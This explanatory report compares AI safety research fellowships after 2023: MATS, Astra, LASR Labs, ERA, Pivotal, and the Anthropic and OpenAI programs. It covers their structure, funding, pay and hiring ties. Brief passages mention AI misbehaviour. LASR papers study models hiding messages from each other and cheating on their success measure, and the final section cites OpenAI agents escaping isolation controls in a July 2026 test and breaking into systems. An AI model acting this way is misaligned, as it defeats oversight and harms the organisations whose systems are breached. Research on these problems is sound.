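# In-Person AI Safety Research Fellowships After 2023: How They Multiplied, Differed and Competed

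## How in-person AI safety fellowships multiplied after 2023

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. New researchers mostly enter it through a research fellowship, a funded, full-time program of roughly two to six months. Each fellow (some programs say scholar) does an AI safety project under an experienced researcher, called a mentor, or elsewhere an advisor or supervisor. Mentors usually have jobs outside the program, at an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, at a nonprofit, or at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Research managers on the program's staff help fellows scope their projects, deal with obstacles and plan their careers. Fellows who start together form a cohort. Larger programs divide a cohort into streams or tracks, each with its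 own mentors or subject, and people apply to each one separately.

The largest program is MATS, which started in late 2021 and is based mainly in Berkeley, California. After 2023 several others grew alongside it: the Astra Fellowship, also in Berkeley; LASR Labs and Pivotal in London; ERA in Cambridge, England; and later the fellowships run by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. All of them look for able early-career researchers and for senior researchers with time to spare, so they may be competing for both. How much this growth has added to competition depends partly on how many of the programs are really new.

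### A week in a fellowship

Fellows spend most of their week on the project. At MATS, they settle its scope with their mentor in the first weeks and revise the plan as results come in. MATS (2026) told applicants that the project has two set milestones, a written proposal or research plan and a poster at a symposium.

*What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by a research manager in the London office, describes a default in which the mentor meets the fellow for 30 minutes a week and discusses only what the fellow did last week and should do next. The research manager helps with everything else, which can include keeping the fellow to their goals, resolving conflicts, planning a career and improving poor sleep.

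Another London manager writes in *About my Job* that the weekly one-to-one also takes about 30 minutes, and that follow-up takes roughly another hour per fellow. In the meeting, the manager and fellow go over results, look for weaknesses in the next experiment and prepare questions for the mentor. The follow-up is largely reading drafts, helping with job and grant applications, and sorting out computing and expenses. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* says a manager handles five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows. At an hour and a half each, the fellows alone would take 22 to 30 hours a week. These figures come from different people and the amount of follow-up varies, but if they hold, a fellow gets about three times as much time from the manager as from the mentor.

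The arrangement leaves the mentor responsible only for research, and it doesn't require managers to be experts in each project. *About my Job* reports that questions about priorities and uncertainties often helped even when the manager understood little of the technical work. It also warns that too much encouragement and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into uninformative experiments. Mentors still matter at half an hour a week. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program.

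*My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes the nine weeks that a fellow with legal training spent at Pivotal in early 2025, working on the liability of AI companies. The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question, reading material from the mentor and sending short documents to outside experts for comment. The next stage was writing drafts and attending sessions in which three fellows at a time presented work for the others to criticize. The fellow rushed to finish a paper in the last three weeks, and regretted not having applied for more jobs meanwhile.

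That fellow had found a mentor only shortly before the start, after three or four preferred mentors were unavailable. Pivotal has since adopted mentor-first selection, in which people apply to a named mentor instead of finding one after admission. ERA still matches fellows with mentors after admission. LASR Labs differs more, since its fellows work in small teams on a joint paper.

### MATS as the model

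MATS stands for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. MATS began as a collaboration between the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and for a while it was called SERI MATS. Its first version was a two-month program for students.

MATS's first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows (30 by another MATS count) and seven mentors, and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The next cohort had 58 fellows. The fourth round, in summer 2023, had 60 fellows and 15 mentors (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), and the round that winter had 63 fellows. MATS also moved its support staff to the research management model that winter. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts that summer's cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

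MATS had more than four fellows for each mentor in 2022 and 1.2 in 2026. Over that period, the number of fellows grew about fourfold and the number of mentors fourteenfold. Some of this difference may come from how mentors are counted, because whole research teams now mentor at MATS alongside individuals. Still, MATS has grown by recruiting mentors much faster than fellows, and every other program needs mentors too.

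MATS also offers some fellows an extension, with further months of funding and workspace after the core program. In Summer 2023 the extension lasted four months, and about half of each early cohort took part. By January 2026 it lasted six to twelve months, and about 75% of fellows continued into it. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones. The extension accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, so the advertised 12 weeks are a misleading measure of the program's length. A fellow who continues stays for nine to fifteen months in total.

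Many participants consider the later months the productive ones. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that many fellows thought the extension was often the only part of the program in which they produced work outsiders could judge. They split evenly on whether they had fallen short of, met or exceeded their own goals.

MATS (2026) reported 631 alumni in its call for the winter 2027 cohort. It offered fellows $6,400 a month, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, and housing, meals and travel.

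### New programs and converted ones

Astra is the clearest case of a new program. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses AI safety organizations, announced it in October 2023 (Constellation, 2023). The program was planned for about 20 fellows and would run from January 8 to April 1, 2024. Fellows would work with experienced advisors at Constellation's office, and Constellation would pay for their housing and travel and give them a stipend. Constellation had already helped run a series of machine learning bootcamps and a month-long research program on the internal workings of AI models, and more than 15 people from those programs had gone on to AI safety jobs.

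LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs. In summer 2023, the program ran for 12 weeks, part-time or full-time, with 22 people in five teams (AI Safety Hub, 2023). Participants were unpaid because the organizers lacked the money. Three of the teams had papers accepted at workshops. In its 2024 calls, LASR Labs kept the small teams and the goal of producing a paper, but made the program full-time and housed it at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that MATS's leaders had co-founded in September 2023. The present program counts as a research fellowship in the sense used above, whereas the 2023 version doesn't because it was unpaid and partly part-time. Felix Hofstätter, a 2023 participant, is among the recent supervisors listed in the program's latest call (LASR Labs, 2026).

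ERA's fellowship has changed its subject since it began inside the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a project founded at the University of Cambridge in April 2021 to reduce risks to humanity's survival. In December 2022 the fellowship's organizers left to form a separate nonprofit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). In summer 2023, ERA said the program still covered biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023) counted 31 fellows that summer.

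The following year, ERA (2024) dropped every subject except AI. A representative cited Cambridge's AI research centers and the careers of alumni who had worked on AI as reasons. Two former research managers publicly disputed these reasons. One, who had managed the AI governance fellows, replied that those fellows had been more senior on average than the others, so their later success was weak evidence for focusing on AI. The other, from the climate side, thought Cambridge's main advantage was its mix of fields and that London might suit a pure AI program better. This manager agreed that AI offered far more jobs to junior people, but doubted that this increased the program's contribution. The manager's reason, which applies to every program in the field, was that many AI fellows might have found such jobs anyway.

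Pivotal, formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), moved its fellowship from Switzerland to London and eventually changed its range of subjects. The summer 2024 fellowship in London would be its fourth (Pivotal Research, 2024), while the organization kept other work elsewhere. The organizers moved the fellowship mainly because Switzerland had few people working on global catastrophic risks, whereas fellows at LISA would be surrounded by them. Access to mentors mattered little because the organizers expected most mentoring to happen online. A commenter pointed out that the move would make the program less distinct from ERA and MATS, and Pivotal largely agreed with the commenter's list of advantages and drawbacks. Tilman Räuker, one of Pivotal's two new directors, had been a research manager at ERA.

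In 2024 Pivotal Research still took fellows in general biosecurity, but its *Applications Open* (2025) listed only AI-related subjects, including the overlap between AI and biology.

AI companies were the last to start fellowships. Anthropic opened its fellows program at the end of 2024. The projects it highlights from the program include a study of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. OpenAI had announced a safety fellowship by April 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Launches Fellowships to Advance AI Safety Research*. Unlike the nonprofit programs, these are run by organizations that also employ researchers.

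A good part of the apparent wave of new fellowships came from existing programs that switched their focus to AI or expanded. LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal all existed in some form by the summer of 2023, before Constellation announced Astra. When ERA narrowed its scope, places that had gone to people working on climate or nuclear risk went to people working on AI. Programs also added places by running more often. Pivotal ran its fourth fellowship in 2024 and had completed seven cohorts, with 129 alumni in total, by spring 2026. ERA, once a summer program, now has winter rounds as well.

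Similar fellowships fall outside this group. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) shows that GovAI, an AI governance research center, was already offering three-month summer and winter fellowships. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* covers the second PIBBSS fellowship, held in 2023, which brought in people from fields that study intelligent behavior in nature. In Massachusetts, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has held two in-person fellowships, the more recent with up to 15 fellows and one to two hours of mentoring a week.

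### Who paid for the growth

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears as a funder of nearly all the nonprofit programs. It recommended $195,000 for the first MATS program in November 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort. The foundation added $1,538,000 for the third and $1,240,840 for the fourth, bringing the total for the four cohorts to almost $4 million, excluding a later separate grant.

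The British programs received smaller sums. AI Safety Hub received £37,359 from Open Philanthropy for its Labs program, and the program received £230,010 under its new name, LASR Labs, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. CHERI received $286,500 from Open Philanthropy for its summer fellowship, and Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* lists about $396,000 for the first London round. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* lists £661,720 (about $823,000) for ERA. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* puts ERA's total from Open Philanthropy at roughly $1.75 million by December 2023.

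These records are most complete for the early years, and they don't show what share of each program's budget the foundation covered. The foundation funded several similar programs at once, and it supported two of them, ERA and Pivotal, both before and after they changed focus. That makes it hard to describe the British programs and MATS as rivals with separate backers.

### How many programs, how many fellows

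By 2025 there were more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships across technical and governance work. Only three prepared people for work other than research. According to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year.

That estimate did not list the programs it covered or distinguish full-time from part-time programs, or in-person from remote ones. A rough sum suggests that it includes many fellows from programs not described here. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would total 360 fellows a year. Pivotal's cohorts have averaged 18, so two would add fewer than 40. Two ERA rounds of the 2023 size would add about 60, and two CBAI rounds at most 30. The total is under 500. To reach even the lower figure, Astra, LASR Labs and the companies would have to supply more than 1,500 others, which is implausible for programs of this type. Much of the remainder probably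 comes from part-time programs such as SPAR, which has offered more than 80 projects in a single round. The estimate is better treated as an upper limit on full-time, in-person places than as a count of them.

The count of programs depends just as much on definitions. Another tally, from 2026, found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy alone, with graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. Either governance programs multiplied very quickly after 2025 or the two tallies used different definitions.

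### Openings in late 2026

The expansion continued through the second half of 2026. MATS (2026) held its first autumn cohort from September 28 to December 4, as it moved from two fellowships a year to three, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations. In August, MATS (2026) also opened applications for a separate Residency, with rolling start dates from early 2027. ERA scheduled an additional fellowship on AI and biosecurity for July to September, and Pivotal launched a Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, which Tilman Räuker lists with a deadline of June 7. ERA had dropped biological risk as a separate subject in 2024. The subject has now returned, and ERA and MATS treat it as a branch of AI risk. No closure or merger among these programs is known from the same months.

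Three of the fellowships now have nearly the same calendar. LASR Labs starts its next round on January 11, 2027, ERA (2026) on January 18 and MATS on January 19, and their application deadlines all fell within two weeks in September. All three are full-time, so a person with several offers can accept only one.

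## Program documents from Berkeley: Astra and the company-run fellowships

In 2026 Constellation ran the Astra Fellowship, handled applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, and supplied the contact address for OpenAI's. Fellows from all three could work at its Berkeley research center. The three programs recruit similar people and partly depend on the same host, so they are hard to treat as independent rivals. Their calls for applications and program pages show clearer differences in how closely each program ties a fellow to a future employer.

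### Astra before and after the gap

Constellation planned twelve weeks for Astra's first cohort, in early 2024, but left the dates flexible and didn't say how large the stipend would be. MATS was running a cohort at about the same time, and a prospective applicant asked why anyone would prefer one program to the other. Someone replied under Constellation's announcement that the main differences were the advisors and the location, since Astra fellows could talk to the researchers who regularly worked in the building. Other commenters thought the choice of advisors was narrow, because most advisors seemed to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or evaluations (tests of what a model can do). They wanted more theoretical work on the nature of agents.

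No Astra cohort ran between April 2024 and January 2026. Constellation called the January 2026 round "the second Astra Fellowship" in an advertisement reprinted in USC Department of Computer Science's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). Constellation doesn't explain the 21-month gap in its calls. The center was still recruiting Visiting Fellows in May 2025, for stays of three to six months, according to USC Department of Computer Science's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). A shortage of money or staff, or a preference for more experienced visitors, would fit this record.

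Because of the gap, Astra did not run for much of the time the other programs were growing, so any competition with it for fellows is fairly recent. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but the gap means this figure comes from a single cohort of about 20 people.

The relaunched program was longer and broader. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* (2025) offered a three- to six-month placement starting January 2, 2026, with a "competitive stipend" and around $15,000 a month per fellow for computing. Fellows could work on empirical research, technical policy and governance, strategy, security, or the infrastructure that supports the field. Constellation also promised to help fellows find jobs in its network, and to help those who wanted to found an organization with hiring and fundraising. Applicants didn't need prior experience in AI safety.

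Constellation set the length of the September 2026 to February 2027 cohort at about five months and the stipend at $8,400 a month. That is $2,000 more than MATS offers for winter 2027, but MATS also provides housing, and Constellation no longer lists housing among Astra's benefits. Berkeley rents could easily use up the difference. UK-based fellows can work from LISA in London, and Constellation allows remote work in rare cases.

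Constellation divided this cohort into two streams. In the empirical stream, fellows do machine learning research on subjects such as AI control, which means keeping an AI system from causing harm even if its goals are wrong. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a compute budget of up to $15,000 a month. Applicants need to program well in Python and know the basics of machine learning and AI safety. They go through an initial screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. After Constellation pairs fellows with mentors, the mentors' organizations pitch projects they want done, and each fellow settles on one with the mentor.

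The strategy and governance stream has more than 25 mentors. Some work at think tanks such as RAND, some at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and some at Coefficient Giving, the foundation that has funded most of the nonprofit fellowships. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* offers fellows $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences instead of a compute budget. A few fellows can do independent research without a mentor, on subjects such as preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Constellation says the bar for this route is high and that it is intended for people who have worked full-time in AI safety for several years.

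The other applicants Constellation wants for the stream have often done another fellowship. It lists MATS alumni as an example of junior professionals, and ERA and Pivotal as examples of programs where mid-career people from policy or law might have been introduced to AI safety. For these people Astra is a later step, so it competes more with the jobs that MATS or ERA alumni might otherwise take than with those programs for beginners. The empirical stream, however, has requirements low enough that the same person could sensibly apply to both it and MATS as a first fellowship.

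### From a shared building to a job

Constellation's office puts Astra fellows near many possible employers. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* records a $3 million grant in June 2023 for the space, which people from roughly 20 organizations were using. Constellation now reports more than 300 visits a week from experts in the field, along with shared meals and weekly seminars.

A fellow might arrive knowing only their mentor. Over lunch or after a seminar, a researcher from another organization hears about the project and suggests a better experiment, then sees a few weeks later what the fellow did with the suggestion. After several months, the researcher knows how the fellow handles a failed result or a badly defined question, which an employer would struggle to learn from a résumé and a few interviews. When the researcher's organization has a vacancy, the fellow hears about it early and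 someone inside can vouch for them. Constellation also has what it calls a talent mobilization team, which helps fellows move into full-time roles and could introduce them to employers if nobody else does.

This account is plausible partly because employers can judge the qualities they want more easily over five months than in an afternoon. Constellation says the organizations it hosts look for strong strategic thinking and "high agency", meaning that a person takes on problems without waiting for instructions.

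There is little direct evidence that it happens often. The best is a testimonial in Constellation's *Programs* from Alex Mallen, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. Mallen credits the Visiting Fellowship with a lasting move to Berkeley and the job at Redwood, and thinks neither would probably have happened as soon without it. This is relevant because it compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, but it is one person's judgment, and Constellation selected it for a promotional page. The Visiting Fellowship is also for people who already do AI safety research full-time, so an Astra fellow who is new to the field may not have the same experience.

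Mentorship could explain many of the jobs even if working in the same building made no difference. In Astra's first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and the scenario they began writing became *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how advanced AI might develop. Fellows from that cohort also co-founded the AI Futures Project. This is probably Astra's best-known success, but it came from a mentor and two fellows who worked well together and might have done the same in another office.

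Admission also makes it harder to tell whether working in the building helps fellows get jobs. Astra applicants must give at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its own network where possible. Some fellows therefore already know people in the building when they arrive, and might have gotten jobs there anyway. Testing whether the building itself helps would require comparing how many in-person fellows and how many remote or London fellows were hired by organizations in the building other than their mentor's. The program pages don't give those numbers. Constellation says only that it expects a person to benefit more from five months there than from doing the same work elsewhere.

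### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs its own program and might later hire the fellows. Its researchers serve as mentors, and projects have to fit the company's research priorities. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. Subjects include interpretability, AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful tendency in order to study it. Anthropic has listed Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks, all senior safety researchers at the company, among the mentors.

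Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot. In its first call, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and pay them $2,100 a week. It mainly sought mid-career technical people moving into AI safety and wanted each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

Anthropic kept its fellows partly separate from the company. The first fellows were not employees. They worked in offices shared with other AI safety researchers and regularly visited Anthropic's. Fellows still mainly use open-source models and the public interfaces to commercial ones, so they can publish their work without revealing much about Anthropic's systems, and outside researchers can check it. This separation also limits what fellows learn about working inside Anthropic, though a mentor can still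 observe them closely for months.

Fellows in the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 could work in Berkeley or London, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. Constellation, which Anthropic calls its "official recruiting partner" for the program, managed the applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. Many of these fellows therefore had some of the same access to other employers as Astra fellows.

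The programs differ more in pay and visa support than in location. Anthropic raised its weekly stipend to $3,850 for the 2026 cohorts, or about $16,700 a month, roughly twice what Astra pays. An Anthropic fellow would receive about $67,000 over four months, while an Astra fellow would receive $42,000 over five. For January 2027, Anthropic advertises $4,615 a week and a workspace in San Francisco for the economics and policy part of its program. A person with offers from both would have a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic, whichever research they preferred. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so someone without the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada can't choose it. Astra supports several kinds of US visa.

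The program has also grown beyond safety. In spring 2026 Anthropic said it was expanding the program across its teams because of its success. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and is a standard part of building commercial models. In the spring posting, Anthropic asked applicants for their preferences but said it would by default consider each of them for every track. Someone who applies to do safety research could therefore be considered for general AI development work. Some of the 200 fellows may have worked on subjects other than safety.

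### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published three figures in less than a year on full-time jobs for its fellows. In the call for applications that closed in January 2026, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By the spring, it gave this share as 25–50%, probably because the share varied between cohorts. According to the current program page, over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. The first two figures count offers and the third counts hires, so the drop from 40% to 35% doesn't show that Anthropic became less willing to hire its fellows.

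The number of people hired has almost certainly grown. Forty percent of a cohort of 10 to 15 is four to six people. If the 35% applies to all 200-plus fellows, Anthropic has hired at least 70, more people than took part in most early MATS cohorts. The number is lower if the 200 includes fellows who haven't finished.

These figures are much stronger evidence of an employer tie than anything Constellation has published about its building, because they count fellows hired by the organization that supervised them. But they don't show how many of these fellows Anthropic would have hired without the program. Anthropic chose them through technical assessments and interviews, and some could probably have passed its ordinary hiring process. The company doesn't guarantee offers, but it tells applicants that doing well may show they would fit a full-time role.

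Anthropic's first call asked for people who wanted to continue in empirical safety research after the fellowship. For the 2026 cohorts, it also wanted people interested in a full-time role at the company. The program still sends fellows to other organizations, but Anthropic now advertises it more openly as a way to join its own staff.

In November 2026 Anthropic extended the model to senior people by opening a Residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI work. It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Placements last from six weeks to six months, preferably in the company's San Francisco offices. The potential mentors include Ethan Perez and Sara Price, who have also been listed as potential mentors for the fellowship. Anthropic's own programs now draw on some of the same senior researchers' time, in addition to any demand from outside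 programs.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's program is newer, and there is less to judge it by. OpenAI (2026) announced it on April 6 as a pilot to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, almost the same five months as Astra. Applications closed on May 3, the same deadline Constellation set for Astra. Fellows could work in Berkeley alongside the others at Constellation, or remotely.

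OpenAI supplies the mentors and expects fellows to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. The priorities range from overseeing AI agents to privacy and ethics, and OpenAI welcomed applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. The announcement doesn't mention jobs at OpenAI. The first fellows are still in the program, so there is no hiring record to compare with Anthropic's.

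The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) is more skeptical. It notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of advanced AI, and it describes the program as directing outside researchers to safety questions at arm's length. The timing is weak evidence about why OpenAI started the fellowship, because the company had already arranged workspace and a contact address with Constellation, which suggests that planning began earlier. The loss of the teams matters more for the fellows, since a company fellowship can lead to safety jobs at that company only if it has safety teams that are hiring.

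| | Astra | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | September 2026 to February 2027 | Starting July 2026 | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 |
| Length | About five months | Four months | Just under five months |
| Stipend | $8,400 a month | $3,850 a week | Monthly; amount not announced |
| Research resources | Up to $15,000 a month for computing (empirical stream) | About $15,000 a month for computing | Compute support and model credits |
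| Workplace | Constellation, or LISA for UK-based fellows | Berkeley, London or remote | Constellation or remote |
| Mentors' employers | Many organizations | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### Three degrees of employer tie

An employer can own a fellowship, share a building with it or lend it mentors, and ownership gives the employer the most control. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their fellowships are for and supply the mentors, and their staff see months of a fellow's work before any hiring decision. Fellows whose research agendas don't interest the company have to go elsewhere.

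Astra belongs to Constellation, an independent nonprofit, and shares a building with employers. Fellows can get to know several organizations at once and may be hired by one that didn't supervise them. But none of these employers is as committed to an Astra fellow as Anthropic is to a fellow it selected, paid and mentored.

MATS uses mentors who work for other organizations. For autumn 2026, it advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others. A mentor who works at Anthropic can recommend a fellow to colleagues there, but the rest of the company may never meet that fellow. MATS also runs its own admissions and extension, so the mentor's employer has less say over who takes part and for how long.

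Many fellows have more than one of these ties. Astra's mentors come from employers, and it shares a building with some employers. An Anthropic fellow in Berkeley in 2026 was in a company-owned program with other possible employers nearby, whereas an OpenAI fellow working remotely might rarely meet anyone from the company in person. The degrees describe how an employer can reach a fellow, but they are a poor guide to how likely a particular fellow is to get a job.

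The ties also affect competition for mentors. When an Anthropic researcher mentors in the company's own program, Anthropic gets both the research and a close look at a possible employee. It shares that advantage with every other employer that might hire the fellow if the researcher mentors at MATS instead. Anthropic therefore has some reason to favor its own program when its researchers' time is short. The calls don't show whether it has done so, and the researchers may have their own preferences.

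### How far to trust the programs' own accounts

Calls for applications are reliable about terms that applicants can check. If an organization advertised $8,400 a month and paid less, its fellows would soon complain. Terms change quickly, and Anthropic's stipend has more than doubled since its first call, so a figure without a date is of little use. Cohort sizes are less certain because the early calls give planned numbers, and an organization may have admitted more or fewer fellows.

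In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A few months later, it attributed the same figure to just one earlier cohort, and its current page says that over 65% of fellows have published work from the program. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, which could explain much of the difference, but anyone who read only the first call would still have expected too much.

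The calls are weakest as evidence about other programs. Constellation says the organizations it hosts find that even candidates from established AI safety programs often lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. This may well be right, but Constellation doesn't name the organizations or say how many agreed, and it was advertising a new stream meant to teach those skills.

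## Program documents from Britain: LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal

None of the three main British programs belongs to an AI company. They recruit mentors from many of the same employers, including Google DeepMind and UK AISI, so employer ties distinguish them less clearly than they do the Berkeley programs. They differ more in the order in which a fellow gets a place, a project and a mentor. LASR Labs admits people first and then lets them choose among projects that come with mentors, whom it calls supervisors. ERA admits people and then looks for mentors who suit them. Pivotal applicants choose a mentor before the admission decision.

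### LASR Labs and the team paper

Fellows at LASR Labs work full-time at LISA for 13 weeks. They spend the first week, called "week 0", studying and criticizing a handful of proposed technical projects, then say which they prefer. Staff form teams of three or four, each with one supervisor. The teams have 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it to a conference or workshop, or post it as a preprint. LASR Labs gives fellows a week to choose because it thinks a team's choice of question often matters more than how well it carries out the work.

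LASR Labs fellows had more projects to choose from at first. For summer 2024, LASR planned to show them about 12. That cohort produced five papers, so if all 12 projects were offered, most never got a team. LASR also reported that every participant the year before had been assigned a project they had rated highly. It did not repeat this in later calls. With only a handful of projects now on offer, some fellows may have to accept one they like less.

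People apply to LASR Labs without knowing who will supervise them. Applications for the spring 2025 cohort closed on October 27, but LASR expected to announce the supervisors by early December and make offers in the middle of that month. Successful applicants could see the names before accepting, but only after they had done the work test and the interview. This suits people who care more about the format than about working with a particular researcher, and it gives LASR more time to find supervisors.

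LASR Labs now expects more technical experience from applicants. In 2024 it asked for strong quantitative skills and "at least some machine learning experience". *LASR Labs: Apply by Oct 27th* (Robertson, 2024), a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, asked for about two years in a relevant postgraduate program or industry job. By summer 2025, LASR wanted experience in machine learning engineering and the ability to explain how a project would lead to real impact. It has no formal minimum, however, and its past fellows include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who were new to AI safety.

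LASR takes only technical projects. In its 2024 and 2025 calls, it described its aim as reducing the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In 2026 it broadened this to existential risk from AI and said every project would address a concrete threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm. The summer 2024 papers suggest that LASR used to interpret "threat model" loosely. Two of the five were about recognizable threats, namely language models hiding messages to each other in ordinary-looking text and honest models learning to cheat on the measure of their success. The other three examined how models represent information internally, which might help against many threats but doesn't start from any particular one.

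### LASR's publication record

LASR's publication record is easier to check than most of what the programs advertise, because conferences publish what they accept. Four of the five teams in 2023 eventually had papers accepted at the ICLR conference or at workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The organizers had counted three when they first reported on that cohort, so early figures can understate the result. In 2024, all five papers were accepted at NeurIPS workshops.

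Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they generally accept shorter, less finished work than the main conference does. The spring 2025 cohort did better than workshop acceptances. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS accepted half of the cohort's papers, and LASR had an oral presentation there, which only a small share of papers receive. In its latest call, LASR mentions three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and a best paper award at a workshop at another conference, ICML. If all three NeurIPS papers came from the spring cohort, it wrote six, and the other three were either rejected by the main conference or submitted elsewhere.

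For cohorts after 2024, LASR has published highlights but no count of papers written and accepted, and some papers may still be in review. For now, the 2023 and 2024 results are the safest guide to what a typical team achieves, and they suggest that a fellow can expect a workshop paper. Pivotal and ERA don't publish comparable counts. Acceptances would be a poor way to rank the three programs because many Pivotal and ERA fellows work on policy, where a brief for a government may be more useful than a conference paper.

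### What a fellow gains and loses in a team

LASR Labs contrasts itself with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. It argues that three or four people working full-time can reach a level of rigor that one person can't. Over 12 weeks, a team puts 36 to 48 person-weeks into one paper. A fellow working alone has nine weeks in a typical Pivotal cohort, or ten at ERA, and has to spend some of that time deciding what to study. One teammate can also rerun another's experiment while a third writes, and a fellow who gets stuck can ask the others instead of waiting for the next mentor meeting.

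LASR doesn't publish how many hours its supervisors work, so the effect on mentoring is harder to measure. Suppose a supervisor meets a team of four for an hour a week. That is 15 minutes per fellow, half of what a MATS research manager describes as the default. But all four hear the whole hour, and they need many of the same explanations. If the four worked separately and each got half an hour, the mentor would spend two hours and have to keep track of four projects. Working in teams therefore gives each fellow less personal attention but lets a busy researcher train more people. LASR quotes a 2024 participant who called their supervisor "very hands-on", but LASR chose the testimonial, and other supervisors may be less involved.

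Credit is more of a problem. An employer can tell from a paper by four fellows and a supervisor that the team could do research, but not who had the main idea or who fixed the experiment. Listing several people as joint first authors doesn't solve this, so the employer has to rely on the supervisor's reference. That makes a fellow's relationship with the supervisor important, even though the fellow shares the supervisor with others. Anthropic, by contrast, set a goal in its first fellowship call that each fellow would be a first or joint first author.

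Working in a team also limits the choice of topic. LASR fellows can influence which project they join, but someone with their own research question will probably have to put it aside. Fellows also depend on teammates they may not have met before. LASR's staff help with this mainly by holding teams to account, which in 2024 was the only compulsory part of the support. Career coaching, talks and reading groups were optional.

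A longer project can partly make up for having fewer people. A Pivotal fellow who spends nine weeks in the program and six months on an extension puts in about 35 weeks of work, nearly as much as the combined total for a LASR team of three. The fellow keeps the topic and most of the credit, but takes more than eight months to do what the team does in three months. The team is probably better for someone who needs a published result before applying for jobs in the spring.

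### ERA and matching after admission

Applicants to ERA answer short essay questions, and ERA invites roughly the top 20% to an interview. The strongest of these have a second, shorter interview, and ERA contacts their references at that stage. ERA develops project ideas with the new fellows and matches them with mentors only after making its final offers, so its list of past mentors is a weak guide to who will be available in the next round.

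ERA's winter 2027 fellowship runs for ten weeks in Cambridge, from January 18 to March 26. Earlier rounds were as short as eight weeks. Fellows receive £10,000, meals during working hours, travel expenses and help with visas. ERA also gives them a mentor, a research manager and a desk in its office.

ERA has three tracks. Technical safety includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their internal workings and designing safeguards. Governance covers laws, international agreements and how AI companies are run. Technical AI governance, which lies between the two, deals with the tools that regulators and others need to check what AI developers are doing. A fellow might study how to use computing hardware to verify a company's claims about a model without revealing the company's secrets.

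ERA argues that too little effort has gone into training people who can work on both technical and policy questions. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation controls in an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A technical safety fellow might study how the controls failed. A governance fellow could ask whom OpenAI should have had to notify and how quickly, while a technical governance fellow might look for ways outsiders could confirm that the next test is better contained. These questions overlap enough that the three fellows would benefit from sharing an office.

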